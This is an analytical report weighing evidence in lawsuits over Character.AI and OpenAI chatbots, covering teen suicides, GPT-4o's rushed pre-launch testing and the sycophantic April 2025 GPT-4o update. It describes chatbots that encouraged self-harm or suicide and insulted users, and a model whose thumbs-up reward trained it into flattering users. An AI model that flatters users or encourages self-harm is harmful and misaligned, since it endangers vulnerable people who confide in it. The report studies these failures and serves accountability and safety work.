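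Kentucky also relies on the February 10, 2022 version of Google's research paper about LaMDA. The state says that Shazeer and De Freitas endorsed the paper's minimal safety objectives, then launched Character.AI seven months later without finishing the future work needed to meet them. This allegation can be checked, unlike the one about Meena, because the paper is public. But researchers routinely list future work at the end of a paper, and an unfinished task is not necessarily a known defect. Kentucky doesn't specify in this allegation which tasks the founders left undone.

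### Character.AI and the death of Sewell Setzer III

On Character.AI, people talk to characters created by the company or other users. Some characters are based on celebrities, historical figures or children's television shows. The model predicts what a character would say next, using a description of the character and the conversation so far. The service grew to more than 20 million monthly users. Until late 2025, it relied on the birthdate a user typed in, so a child could sign up as an adult.

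Shazeer expected vulnerable people to use Character.AI. In a January 2023 podcast he said it would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed." He also compared the field to alchemy, in which you try something and see what happens, and said the most fun part was to "throw something out there" and let people use it however they wanted. These remarks are evidence of enthusiasm and thin preparation, not of a known danger, but they make it hard to argue that lonely or depressed users came as a surprise.

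Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. The Kentucky Attorney General summarises the lawsuit's account. Within a month or two of starting to use Character.AI, Sewell became withdrawn and spent more time alone in his room. He developed problems at school, and doctors diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. He had sexual conversations with chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of them. He told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and was messaging it moments before his death. The family alleges that the chatbot was the first to bring up suicide.

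The chat logs show what the chatbot wrote, but they can't show what would have happened without it, as in other such cases. The order of events fits his mother's account, though mental illness often begins in adolescence.

Other families sued later. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Sewell, but her parents did not sue until September 2025. According to a *60 Minutes* report that Kentucky cites, she mentioned her intention to a chatbot 55 times, and the app never notified her parents or sought help for her. If that is right, the company had transcripts of a child in crisis before Sewell died. They would have been an internal warning only if someone had read them, and the complaint doesn't allege that anyone had by then.

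The company announced a series of changes after Garcia sued, starting on the day she filed:

- **October 2024:** a pop-up directing users to a crisis line when they typed certain phrases, model changes for minors, a revised disclaimer that the characters are not real people, and a notice after an hour of use.
- **December 2024:** limits on which characters minors could talk to, intended to leave only those the company had reviewed.
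- **March 2025:** reports to parents on how long a teenager used the service and with which characters, but not on what they discussed.
- **October 2025:** a bar on open-ended chat for users under 18, to take effect by late November.

The company called the last of these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company had announced new age-checking technology, but Kentucky says children can still get into open-ended chats by entering a false birthdate.

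Most of these measures needed no scientific breakthrough. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on one of the most advanced conversational models in the world, and their company could easily have added a pop-up with a crisis line number in 2022. Whether or not anyone had warned them about suicide, leaving it out is hard to excuse when the founder was recommending the product to depressed people.

### Google's part in Character.AI

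Garcia also sued Google. Harrison Dupré reported that her lawsuit and another by families in Texas accused Google of giving Character.AI immense support and using the startup as an arm's-length testing ground for humanlike companions. On this account, Google knew the technology was dangerous and let another company release it.

Google replied that it and Character.AI were "completely separate, unrelated companies" and that it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model. A Google spokesman repeated in October 2026 that the company had played no part in developing the products, Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*.

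Google and Character.AI had dealings before Sewell's death. Character.AI publicised Google's investment in the form of cloud computing, and Google named Character.AI its "Best with AI" app of 2023. In August 2024, six months after Sewell died, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the startup's technology, and Shazeer, De Freitas and 30 other employees went back to Google as part of the deal. This was the largest transaction between the companies, but it can't have contributed to his death because it came afterwards. Plaintiffs would have to rely on the earlier support, and supplying a company with computing power is very different from designing its chatbot.

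By then, Google's researchers had put a much more explicit warning in writing. An April 2024 paper by 20 current and former researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, described how chatbots that build trust through flattery or simulated empathy could manipulate people. It noted that children are easier to persuade than adults, and that a user could be "persuaded to take their own life."

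Harrison Dupré presents this as a warning of "those exact dangers", and the match is close. But the paper appeared 19 months after Character.AI's launch and two months after Sewell's death, so it can't have informed any decision that affected him. It was also a general research paper, not a review of Character.AI, and is relevant mainly to the August 2024 deal. Google declined to tell Harrison Dupré whether its leaders knew of the paper when they agreed to the payment, or whether they had fully reviewed Character.AI's safety before investing. If they knew of the paper, they paid for technology of a kind their own researchers had called dangerous. That would reflect badly on Google, but would not show that it had caused earlier harm.

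A judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed in May 2025, but she settled with both Character.AI and Google in January 2026, so no jury will decide her case. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records, reports that the settled cases against Character.AI ended in dismissal in October 2026 and that no court had by then found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Defendants settle because they expect to lose, because a trial would be expensive or because they don't want their documents read aloud in public, and we can't tell from the settlement which of these applied. The settlement also removed one of the best chances for a court to examine Google's own records on Meena and LaMDA.

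### What Kentucky says Character.AI knew

Kentucky sued Character Technologies, Shazeer and De Freitas, but not Google, on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first chatbot harm suit brought by a state.

The state's claims concern consumer protection, privacy and unjust enrichment rather than product liability, so much of the case depends on the difference between what the company told the public and what it knew. In early 2024, the company said on its website that its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others." A reader could take that as a promise or as an aspiration. The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,000 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law, which gives it a strong reason to prove what the company knew.

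The January complaint had long passages blacked out. During their investigation, the state's lawyers had obtained documents that Character.AI marked confidential, and a state law and a confidentiality agreement limited what the lawyers could publish. On October 7, 2026, the attorney general filed an unredacted version. It alleges that in chats from 2025, one chatbot insulted a user's appearance and recommended an extreme fast, and another encouraged a user who was considering self-harm.

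It also includes a user's March 2025 email to the company's help center. According to Horwitz, the user reported that a chatbot had turned aggressive, mocked them as a child with a mental illness and urged them to kill themselves. The Kentucky Attorney General says the help center replied automatically that it would look into the report. The complaint cites two more messages to the company, one from a reporter in January 2025 and one from a minor in June.

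This is fairly good evidence that complaints were reaching the company, but weaker evidence of what its leaders knew, because an automated reply doesn't show that anybody read the email. All three messages also arrived at least 11 months after Sewell's death. Kentucky uses them to argue that the safeguards of late 2024 did not work, since effective safeguards would have prevented such conversations. A few failures among 20 million users show that the safeguards sometimes failed, but not how often.

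The circumstances of the chats are also unclear, as Horwitz notes. Users write the characters on the service, so someone could have created a cruel one on purpose or goaded one into cruelty. The state alleges that at least some of the users were children, and a child who met such a character would be at risk no matter who had written it. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour and could not. But this was one journalist's informal attempt, made after the company had added further protections, so it is weak evidence about the chatbots of 2025.

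Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters about the unredacted filing. When Kentucky first sued, the company said in a statement that it would "continue to defend our technology and our commitment to user safety" (WKMS, 2026).

Neither the January complaint nor Reuters' account of the October version describes a Character.AI employee telling the founders before launch that the product was unsafe. Kentucky's case about what the founders knew in September 2022 depends on their years at Google. In several places the complaint alleges only that the defendants "knew or should have known" of the danger, so the state could win on some points without proving actual knowledge.

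More states have since repeated the charge. In October 2026 a coalition of attorneys general told a bankruptcy court that the company had marketed Character.AI as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks," according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a blog report. Their notice cites Kentucky's complaint for some of its facts, so the number of states that signed is weaker evidence than it appears. But several of the states had investigated the company themselves and say they found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law.

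### What caution achieves when the makers can leave

Google kept Meena and LaMDA from the public, but the engineers who had built them launched a similar product at Character.AI, where fewer people could block a release. Google's refusal therefore did nothing to protect a teenager in Florida from this kind of chatbot.

Google's delay may have done some good elsewhere. Google had many more users than a startup, so a release in 2021 could have put an immature chatbot in front of far more children than Character.AI reached in its first year. The delay would have been more useful if Google had explained its decision in enough detail for parents, regulators and other developers to act on it. They could learn very little from Shazeer's remark about products that "can say anything".

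The refusal also proved expensive for Google and profitable for the engineers. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after Character.AI's launch, and Google suddenly seemed to be falling behind. It then paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back the people who had left. Shazeer and De Freitas reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars, though Harrison Dupré does not specify whether that was each or combined. Engineers and managers can now see that blocking a project on safety grounds may cost the company a lot of money, and that the engineers may earn a lot by leaving.

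OpenAI's break with Replika had a similar limit. It might protect OpenAI's reputation without protecting Replika's users, because a companion app that loses its model supplier can look for another or train its own model.

Voluntary caution can also disappear when a company is sold. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, five days after Kentucky's unredacted filing. It had more than $50 million in debt, blamed high development costs, and planned an auction with an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney's characters, alleging that some chatbots were sexually exploitive and dangerous to children. On November 4, the court approved the bidding rules, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*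 (2026).

A buyer of Character.AI would inherit its ban on open-ended chat for minors. In the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states object that the limits on minors are voluntary and incomplete, and that a future owner could reverse them. Google's refusal had the same weakness. A safety decision that depends on particular managers lasts only as long as they control the technology, whereas a law or a court order could also bind the next owner.

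### Whether a warning at one company counts against another

To show that a company actually knew of a danger, a plaintiff needs evidence that the warning reached the people in charge. This is usually difficult when the warning came from a different company. Character.AI's founders, however, brought knowledge of the warning with them from Google, which is why their history there matters so much to Kentucky's case. The state also uses the Meena allegation to argue that a Kentucky court has jurisdiction over De Freitas personally. But the founders could only have known what Google told them, and the available evidence shows that Google was worried but not what it was worried about.

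A plaintiff who has to show only that a company should have known of a danger doesn't have to prove that a warning reached it. Krueger's tests had nothing to do with Character.AI, but they show how easily the company could have checked for the danger. One employee found dangerous replies in a 2020 model by asking it about suicide and eating disorders. A developer preparing to launch a companion chatbot in 2022 could have asked its own model the same questions in a day. The tests can't show that Character.AI had heard of the danger, because they weren't widely known until the Times reported them in 2025.

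Google had reason to be wary of humanlike chatbots well before Character.AI existed, but knowing that a kind of product is risky does not make a company responsible for one that somebody else built. A plaintiff suing Google would also need evidence that it helped create or control Character.AI, such as records of what Google supplied and what it asked for in return before February 2024.

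## The May 2024 launch of GPT-4o and the claim that safety testing was cut to a week

Many of the lawsuits over ChatGPT allege that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to a single week so that it could launch GPT-4o ahead of Google. OpenAI did compress one set of tests into about a week, and a representative of the team that ran them has said so. But those tests covered dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. The evidence for the more dramatic parts of the allegation is much weaker.

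### The launch

OpenAI presented GPT-4o in a livestream on May 13, 2024, as a faster and cheaper model for ChatGPT (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features*). Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, hosted the event, which took place the day before Google's annual developer conference.

Most of what is publicly known about the weeks before the launch comes from two press reports, both of which depend on anonymous sources. The Washington Post published the first in July 2024, and the Sun Journal carried the full text. The second is *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024). The table combines these reports with the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's own report on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

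| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early March | Outside red teamers start testing early versions of the model |
| April | The team responsible for catastrophic-risk tests sees that time will be short and agrees on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders |
| A few weeks before launch | The team starts dry runs |
| Before the final tests | OpenAI invites employees to a launch party |
| Last days before launch | The team runs the tests, in one week by one account and nine days by the other |
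| May 13 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o, with text output only |
| May 14 | Google holds its event, and OpenAI announces the resignation of its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever |
| Late June | The outside red teaming ends, except on the version for software developers |
| August 8 | OpenAI publishes the system card |

The Carrier complaint, filed in June 2026, alleges that OpenAI originally scheduled the release for later in the year and that Altman moved it up when he learned of Google's plans. The complaint cites no source for the original schedule, and the Post's account shows only that OpenAI's leaders had a May launch in mind by April. The alleged motive has better support, because several sources told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI knew about Google's event and chose May 13 to draw attention away from it. OpenAI denies this and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine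 when it releases a model.

The party invitations have become the most quoted detail. One person told the Post that OpenAI planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and added, "We basically failed at the process." The Carrier complaint attributes these words to an OpenAI employee, but the Post identified the speaker only as one of three people familiar with the matter.

The invitations suggest that nobody expected the tests to change the launch date. That is less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests turned up anything alarming.

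### Whether OpenAI cut months of testing to a week

The one-week figure is the best supported of the claims. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, told the Post that the evaluations took place within a week. He said this was long enough to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and this was "just not the best way to do it." A source told Kahn and colleagues that teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. The accounts differ by two days but agree that testing was rushed. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. She also said OpenAI would allow more time in future, which is close to an admission that it had allowed too little.

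The Carrier complaint compares GPT-4o's one week with more than six months of safety evaluations for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. But the week covers only the final catastrophic-risk tests, while the six months cover all of GPT-4's safety evaluations. More than 100 outside red teamers worked on GPT-4o in four phases, according to its system card. They started about ten weeks before the launch, which is much more than one week but still much less than six months.

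Red teaming continued until late June, six weeks after the public launch on May 13. The first of the four phases used only ten people and single exchanges, while the later ones used 30 to 65 people and longer conversations. OpenAI doesn't date the phases, so we can't tell how much of the more realistic testing came before the launch. Two outside laboratories, METR and Apollo Research, also did their tests after the launch.

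The complaint also quotes a tester who called the reduction in testing time "reckless" and a "recipe for disaster." It cites an April 2025 Financial Times article, published 11 months after the launch, with a headline about testing times at OpenAI in general. The complaint does not show that the tester had worked on GPT-4o.

### Whether Altman overruled the safety staff

The Carrier complaint, like the Raines', alleges that Altman's safety team demanded more time and that he "personally overruled them." The sentence making this allegation in the Carrier complaint has no footnote, though many of the sentences around it do.

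Kahn and colleagues report a different account from one source, who said the safety teams pleaded with Murati, not Altman. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the date could not be changed.

Both versions could be true. Murati may have been passing on Altman's decision, and a chief executive bears some responsibility for the date of a major launch even if no one asks him to move it. But the word "personally" matters because Altman is a defendant in the Carrier case. So far, only one anonymous source supports the claim that staff asked for more time and were refused, and only the complaints allege that Altman was the one who refused.

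According to the same article, the launch Altman pushed for against the judgment of staff was that of o1, a later model, in September 2024. Many of the teams under Murati thought o1 was not ready, and a source said the company overruled them. Two members of the OpenAI board's safety committee responded that the company had tested o1 rigorously and delivered it safely.

### Whether the safety team opposed the release

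In August 2025 Jay Edelson, the Raines' lead lawyer, wrote in a post that the family expected to prove at trial that OpenAI's safety staff had opposed releasing GPT-4o and that Sutskever "quit over it." Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* quotes the post. The post is not evidence for either claim, though Edelson may know of some.

According to the published accounts, employees objected to the testing process, not to the release of GPT-4o. Kahn and colleagues report that testing was not entirely finished or verified by launch day, but that the safety team had preliminarily assessed the model as safe to release. The Post reported that employees expected it to pass. They were dismayed that OpenAI was treating the first big chance to apply its new testing framework as an afterthought.

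After the launch, according to Kahn and colleagues' source, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's minds or get them to do something. The researcher told others that the risk might be "high" instead of "medium." OpenAI's rules barred it from releasing a model with a high rating, so if the researcher was right, the company had broken them. OpenAI said that the higher ratings came from a flaw in how the later tests were done. It also said that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely, but this is a poor argument because nobody was counting the people it might have harmed.

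Outsiders can't settle that dispute without the test results. Even if OpenAI's explanation is wrong, the finding was not a warning that managers ignored, because they didn't have it before the launch. It does show the risk of rushing, since a team with another month might have found the problem, or the flaw in the test, before the release.

The lack of named witnesses doesn't count for much against the claim, since people with stronger evidence may have kept quiet. Kahn and colleagues' interviewees asked for anonymity because they feared breaking nondisclosure clauses. In June 2024 several current and former employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to let their staff warn regulators and the public about risks.

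### Why the safety researchers left

Sutskever had no obvious part in the launch, though people connect his resignation with it because the resignation became public the next day. He had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and had not returned to work at OpenAI after Altman came back. The Carrier complaint also says that Altman "infuriated" Sutskever by rushing launches, but the Bloomberg article it cites is from November 2023, six months before GPT-4o launched, so the article can't have been about that launch.

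In a deposition on October 1, 2025, Sutskever said under oath that he left OpenAI because he "had a big new vision" that suited a new company better, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. He had reasons to be tactful, since he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. But in the same deposition he acknowledged writing memos that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." His distrust of Altman may well have contributed to his leaving, but there is no good evidence that GPT-4o did.

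Jan Leike's criticism of his own employer is much stronger evidence for the plaintiffs than an anonymous remark, because he put his name to it and had seen the events himself. He led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever and resigned within days of the launch. On May 17, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Fortune (2024) reports that he also described his team as "sailing against the wind" and short of computing power, and that five people familiar with the team's work backed him up.

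This evidence concerns OpenAI's priorities rather than a particular test. The Superalignment team studied how to control future AI systems much more intelligent than people. Its shortage of computing power had worsened after the fight over Altman's job in November 2023, long before the final tests on GPT-4o. Leike's remark about "processes" could include those tests, but he didn't say so in the posts Fortune quotes.

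Altman responded to the criticism by saying "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it." Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then explained the company's overall strategy in a May 18 post, which Fortune (2024) reproduces in part. By the end of the month, Leike had joined Anthropic, a rival, and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

The introduction to the Carrier complaint gets this sequence wrong. It describes Leike's warning and Altman's promise, then alleges that OpenAI "did not do what Altman promised" and rushed GPT-4o to market. The launch came first, and the complaint gives the correct order some 20 pages later. The wrong order makes Leike's post look like an internal warning that Altman accepted and then ignored, when it was a public criticism made after the launch.

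Other people left over a longer period. William Saunders, a research engineer who later described "rushed and not very solid" safety work at OpenAI, had resigned in February, before the tests. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) had left by August. Miles Brundage, who led a team advising on policy, left in October (Meyer, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, 2024). The departures probably had several causes, since they began before the launch and continued for five months after it, although the complaint alleges that the rushed launch "triggered an exodus."

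Gretchen Krueger also resigned in May 2024. She had tested an OpenAI model on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts four years earlier, so her experience was much closer to the harms in the lawsuits than Leike's or Sutskever's. But her public criticism that September was about OpenAI's plan to remove its nonprofit's control over the business.

### What the Musk trial added

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company over its conversion to a for-profit business, and the case went to trial in the spring of 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that he had collected evidence of Altman's alleged dishonesty for the board. Murati testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and sometimes deceived her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

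According to the Carrier complaint, former board member Helen Toner testified that Altman launched GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the company's Deployment Safety Board. The complaint also says Murati testified that Altman had lied to her about the safety review of a model, which it doesn't name. A jury that believes this testimony may be more likely to believe that Altman also disregarded a review of GPT-4o. But Toner had left the board months before GPT-4o's launch, and a pattern of behaviour does not prove what happened on a particular occasion.

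The Carrier family's lawyers filed their complaint after this testimony and quoted it at length. A sworn statement that Altman overruled the GPT-4o safety team would have helped their case, but they quoted none, which suggests that the trial didn't produce one.

The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case was about OpenAI's structure, so the verdict doesn't clear the company of rushing GPT-4o. The trial and the discovery before it weakened the claim about Sutskever but left the other claims about the launch about as well supported as before. Murati could do much more to settle who refused the extra time if lawyers in the ChatGPT cases ask her under oath.

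### What the rushed tests could have found

Even if every allegation about the week were true, plaintiffs would still need to connect it to a user's dependence or suicide. The preparedness tests were meant to detect catastrophes, which OpenAI defined as events that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. The system card reports the results in four categories:

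- **Hacking: low risk.** Given ten attempts at each task, GPT-4o solved 19 percent of high-school-level hacking challenges, none at college level and 1 percent at professional level.
- **Biological threats: low risk.** The testers compared how well experts and novices answered relevant questions with the model's help and with only the internet.
- **Autonomy: low risk.** The model failed all 100 attempts at tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources.
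- **Persuasion: medium risk, but only just.** Articles and chatbots by GPT-4o were no more persuasive overall than professional human writing, but did better in 3 of 12 comparisons.

Hacking, biological threats and autonomy have little to do with the harms in the lawsuits. Persuasion is more relevant, since a persuasive chatbot might talk someone into something dangerous, but the testers measured changes in political opinion. A model that didn't change political opinions could still deepen the despair of someone who confides in it every day. OpenAI has since given persuasion a smaller place in its framework. Fortune quotes the AI researcher Oren Etzioni calling that a mistake, while a safety researcher thought it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release.

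The outside red teamers did more relevant testing. They included people with expertise in psychology, healthcare and child safety, and they looked at self-harm and the risks of a humanlike model. Many of them had conversations of several turns, so not all testing of GPT-4o used single prompts, although the Raines' criticism may still hold for the automated tests. But the red teamers' main task was to examine the model's new ability to speak, and most of the conversations in the lawsuits were typed. For text and images, OpenAI reported finding no risks beyond those it had already described for GPT-4.

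### Early signs of emotional reliance

The system card has a short section on emotional reliance. OpenAI wrote that during early testing, including red teaming and internal trials, it had seen people use language that might indicate they were forming a connection with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company said these instances appeared benign but it wanted to investigate what might happen over longer periods.

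It went on to describe how people might form social relationships with the model and need other people less, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. It also said that a model that remembers key details about a user could be a compelling product but create "the potential for over-reliance and dependence."

The system card is OpenAI's own written statement, so it is far better evidence than an anonymous account of a party invitation. It shows that OpenAI had considered dependence a risk of GPT-4o by August 2024. Whether OpenAI knew of the risk before the launch is unclear, because the card gives no date for the "early testing" and some of the red teaming took place afterwards. The section on reliance also doesn't discuss suicide or delusions, and sadness at saying goodbye to a chatbot is much less serious than a crisis.

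The card's date weakens the lawsuits less than it might seem, because Adam Raine began to use ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, a month after OpenAI published the card. According to the Carrier complaint, OpenAI introduced a memory feature that September and had it on by default. If so, the company had described the danger of a chatbot that remembers its users before it released the feature. OpenAI followed up on its promise of more research through the study with MIT, which began with a survey that November, but it kept selling the product in the meantime.

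### Two ways to connect the launch to the harm

Plaintiffs can answer the objection about catastrophic-risk tests in two ways.

They can argue that the rush affected all of the testing. If OpenAI gave so little time to the tests it had promised the White House and announced as a scientific advance, it is unlikely to have spent long on the less prestigious ones. More time can also reveal problems that nobody planned to look for. The Carrier complaint cites someone who helped test GPT-4 and said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

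This is plausible, but a shortage of time was probably not the main reason OpenAI missed these harms. Its release checks still had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, almost a year later, so a longer schedule in 2024 would mostly have meant more of the same checks. Tests like Krueger's also weren't especially slow. A few people could have played distressed users in some long conversations within nine days.

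The fallback plan also weakens this argument. If the preparedness team had found something alarming, OpenAI would have released an earlier version of GPT-4o, which might have encouraged dependence just as much. The Carrier complaint also alleges that ChatGPT kept replying appropriately to Alice Carrier throughout 2024, and it blames later updates for the change. If so, more testing before the rushed May 2024 launch might not have prevented her death in July 2025.

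The other answer is that OpenAI knew of the risk regardless of what happened that week. Krueger's tests, the staff discussions after Bing's chatbot declared its love for a columnist, and the system card all support this. So does OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update, in which the company wrote that it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while," though it didn't say since when. The Carrier complaint adds that in 2023 Altman called *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI, "incredibly prophetic" and an inspiration.

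This is the better argument. It relies mostly on named people and OpenAI's own documents, and it would hold even if the Post's and Fortune's sources were wrong about the schedule. Its weakness is that OpenAI's knowledge was general. The company could reply that it had identified a possible problem, seen only mild signs of it and commissioned research, as a responsible company should. To defeat that reply, plaintiffs would need evidence that someone at OpenAI had seen a specific version of the model behave dangerously with vulnerable users, and that the company released it or kept it available anyway.

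## The April 2025 update to GPT-4o that testers said felt wrong

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. In a post-mortem on May 2, OpenAI admitted that it had made a mistake by releasing the update even though some of its expert testers were uneasy about it. This evidence comes from the company itself, whereas most of the evidence that OpenAI ignored its staff before the May 2024 launch comes from anonymous sources. Employees later told reporters things that the company's account of the update leaves out.

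### How training made ChatGPT flatter its users

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy" once they were combined.

One change was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback helps developers spot mistakes, but it also tends to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not explain what the primary signal measures.

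Adding a new reward can change which answer training favours. In an invented example, a user asks whether to spend their savings on opening a café, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The developers start with two rewards, then add a third for thumbs-up ratings and reduce the weights of the first two to make room for it.

| Reward (all numbers invented) | Weight before | Weight after | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
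|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Thumbs-up | none | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Total before** | | | **0.78** | **0.62** |
| **Total after** | | | **0.63** | **0.71** |

The answers are the same as before, and the two original rewards combined are still 0.10 higher for the frank one. But the thumbs-up reward is 0.18 higher for the flattering one, so the flattering answer now gets the higher total. Training on many such prompts would teach the model to flatter.

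Testing each change separately can miss this kind of reversal. Suppose instead that the frank answer starts with a lead of 0.16 and three changes each reduce that lead by 0.07. The frank answer stays ahead with any one or two of the changes, but with all three, the flattering answer wins by 0.05.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects other explanations from OpenAI staff. Joanne Jang, who headed Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed a system message with unintended effects. These explanations are compatible, since training and the system prompt both shape how a model behaves. But OpenAI has not published an experiment that retrains the model without the thumbs-up reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed.

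Sycophancy was already a well-known risk. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher described the danger of "sycophant models" in 2021 and that Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models that predict which answers people will prefer often chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over an accurate one. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic," but the company had no launch test to check whether a model followed it.

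### What the checks found

Engineers created many versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. Some OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects a user's views or mood, but their work was not yet part of the launch checks.

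OpenAI then ran an A/B test. Users preferred the answers of a version that staff came to call HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. By then, his team treated the rate at which people returned as an important measure of success.

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company treats return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. They often are, but people may also come back because the chatbot praises them. Comparing several versions makes this problem worse, because if people like flattery, the most flattering version has a good chance of winning.

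OpenAI had relied on users' preferences before. In August 2024 it released an update to GPT-4o, saying in its *Model Release Notes* that users tended to prefer the new version but that it couldn't describe exactly how the answers had changed.

The last check was a "vibe check" by the Model Behavior team. A member told the Times that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep a conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language.

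The A/B test gave OpenAI little reason to discount the testers' judgment. If HH flattered people too much, users would probably like it and experienced testers would probably find it excessive, which is what happened. To show the testers were wrong, OpenAI would have needed to measure something else, such as how often HH agreed with users who were mistaken.

### The decision to release it

OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers." It launched the update because the users who tried the model had responded well. The company concluded that this was "the wrong call" and that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other checks.

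OpenAI's account is very good evidence that the testers' concern reached the people who decided on the release. The company had no obvious reason to invent a story that made it look worse, and it published the account almost four months before the Raines sued. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on April 29 and did not mention the testers. OpenAI has not named the person who approved the launch.

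OpenAI said some testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off, and that their main concern was its tone and style. The company later acknowledged that sycophancy can raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. But neither OpenAI nor the Times reports that any tester predicted HH would endanger people in a crisis.

The company's leaders had another reason to be careful. In March, Altman and others had received a surge of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that this "got it on our radar."

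The Times does not report that anyone connected these emails with HH. If someone had, the testers' unease would have looked less like a matter of taste. OpenAI also expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so it would probably have lost little by waiting a few weeks to build a sycophancy test. Releasing the update without one was a poor decision even given what OpenAI knew at the time.

### Whether staff had named the problem

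OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing." But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel specifically to discuss HH's sycophancy.

Both accounts could be literally true. The team may have used the channel for informal discussion and left the word "sycophancy" out of its test results. The team might even have created the channel after the launch, since the Times describes it before the decision but gives no date for it. Still, complaining that a model validates people in over-the-top language means complaining about sycophancy, even without using the word. If the channel existed before the release, OpenAI's sentence gives a misleading impression of how well its staff understood the problem.

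Three employees agree that the channel existed, which is fairly good evidence. The company's Slack records could show when the discussion began and whether anyone involved in the decision had read it.

Later retellings have made the warning stronger. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the Times investigation, states that Model Behavior "warned against the release." The Times reported only that the team said HH felt off. Neither the Times nor OpenAI describes testers asking anyone to stop the launch, and testers can think a model needs more work without asking for that.

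### The release and the rollback

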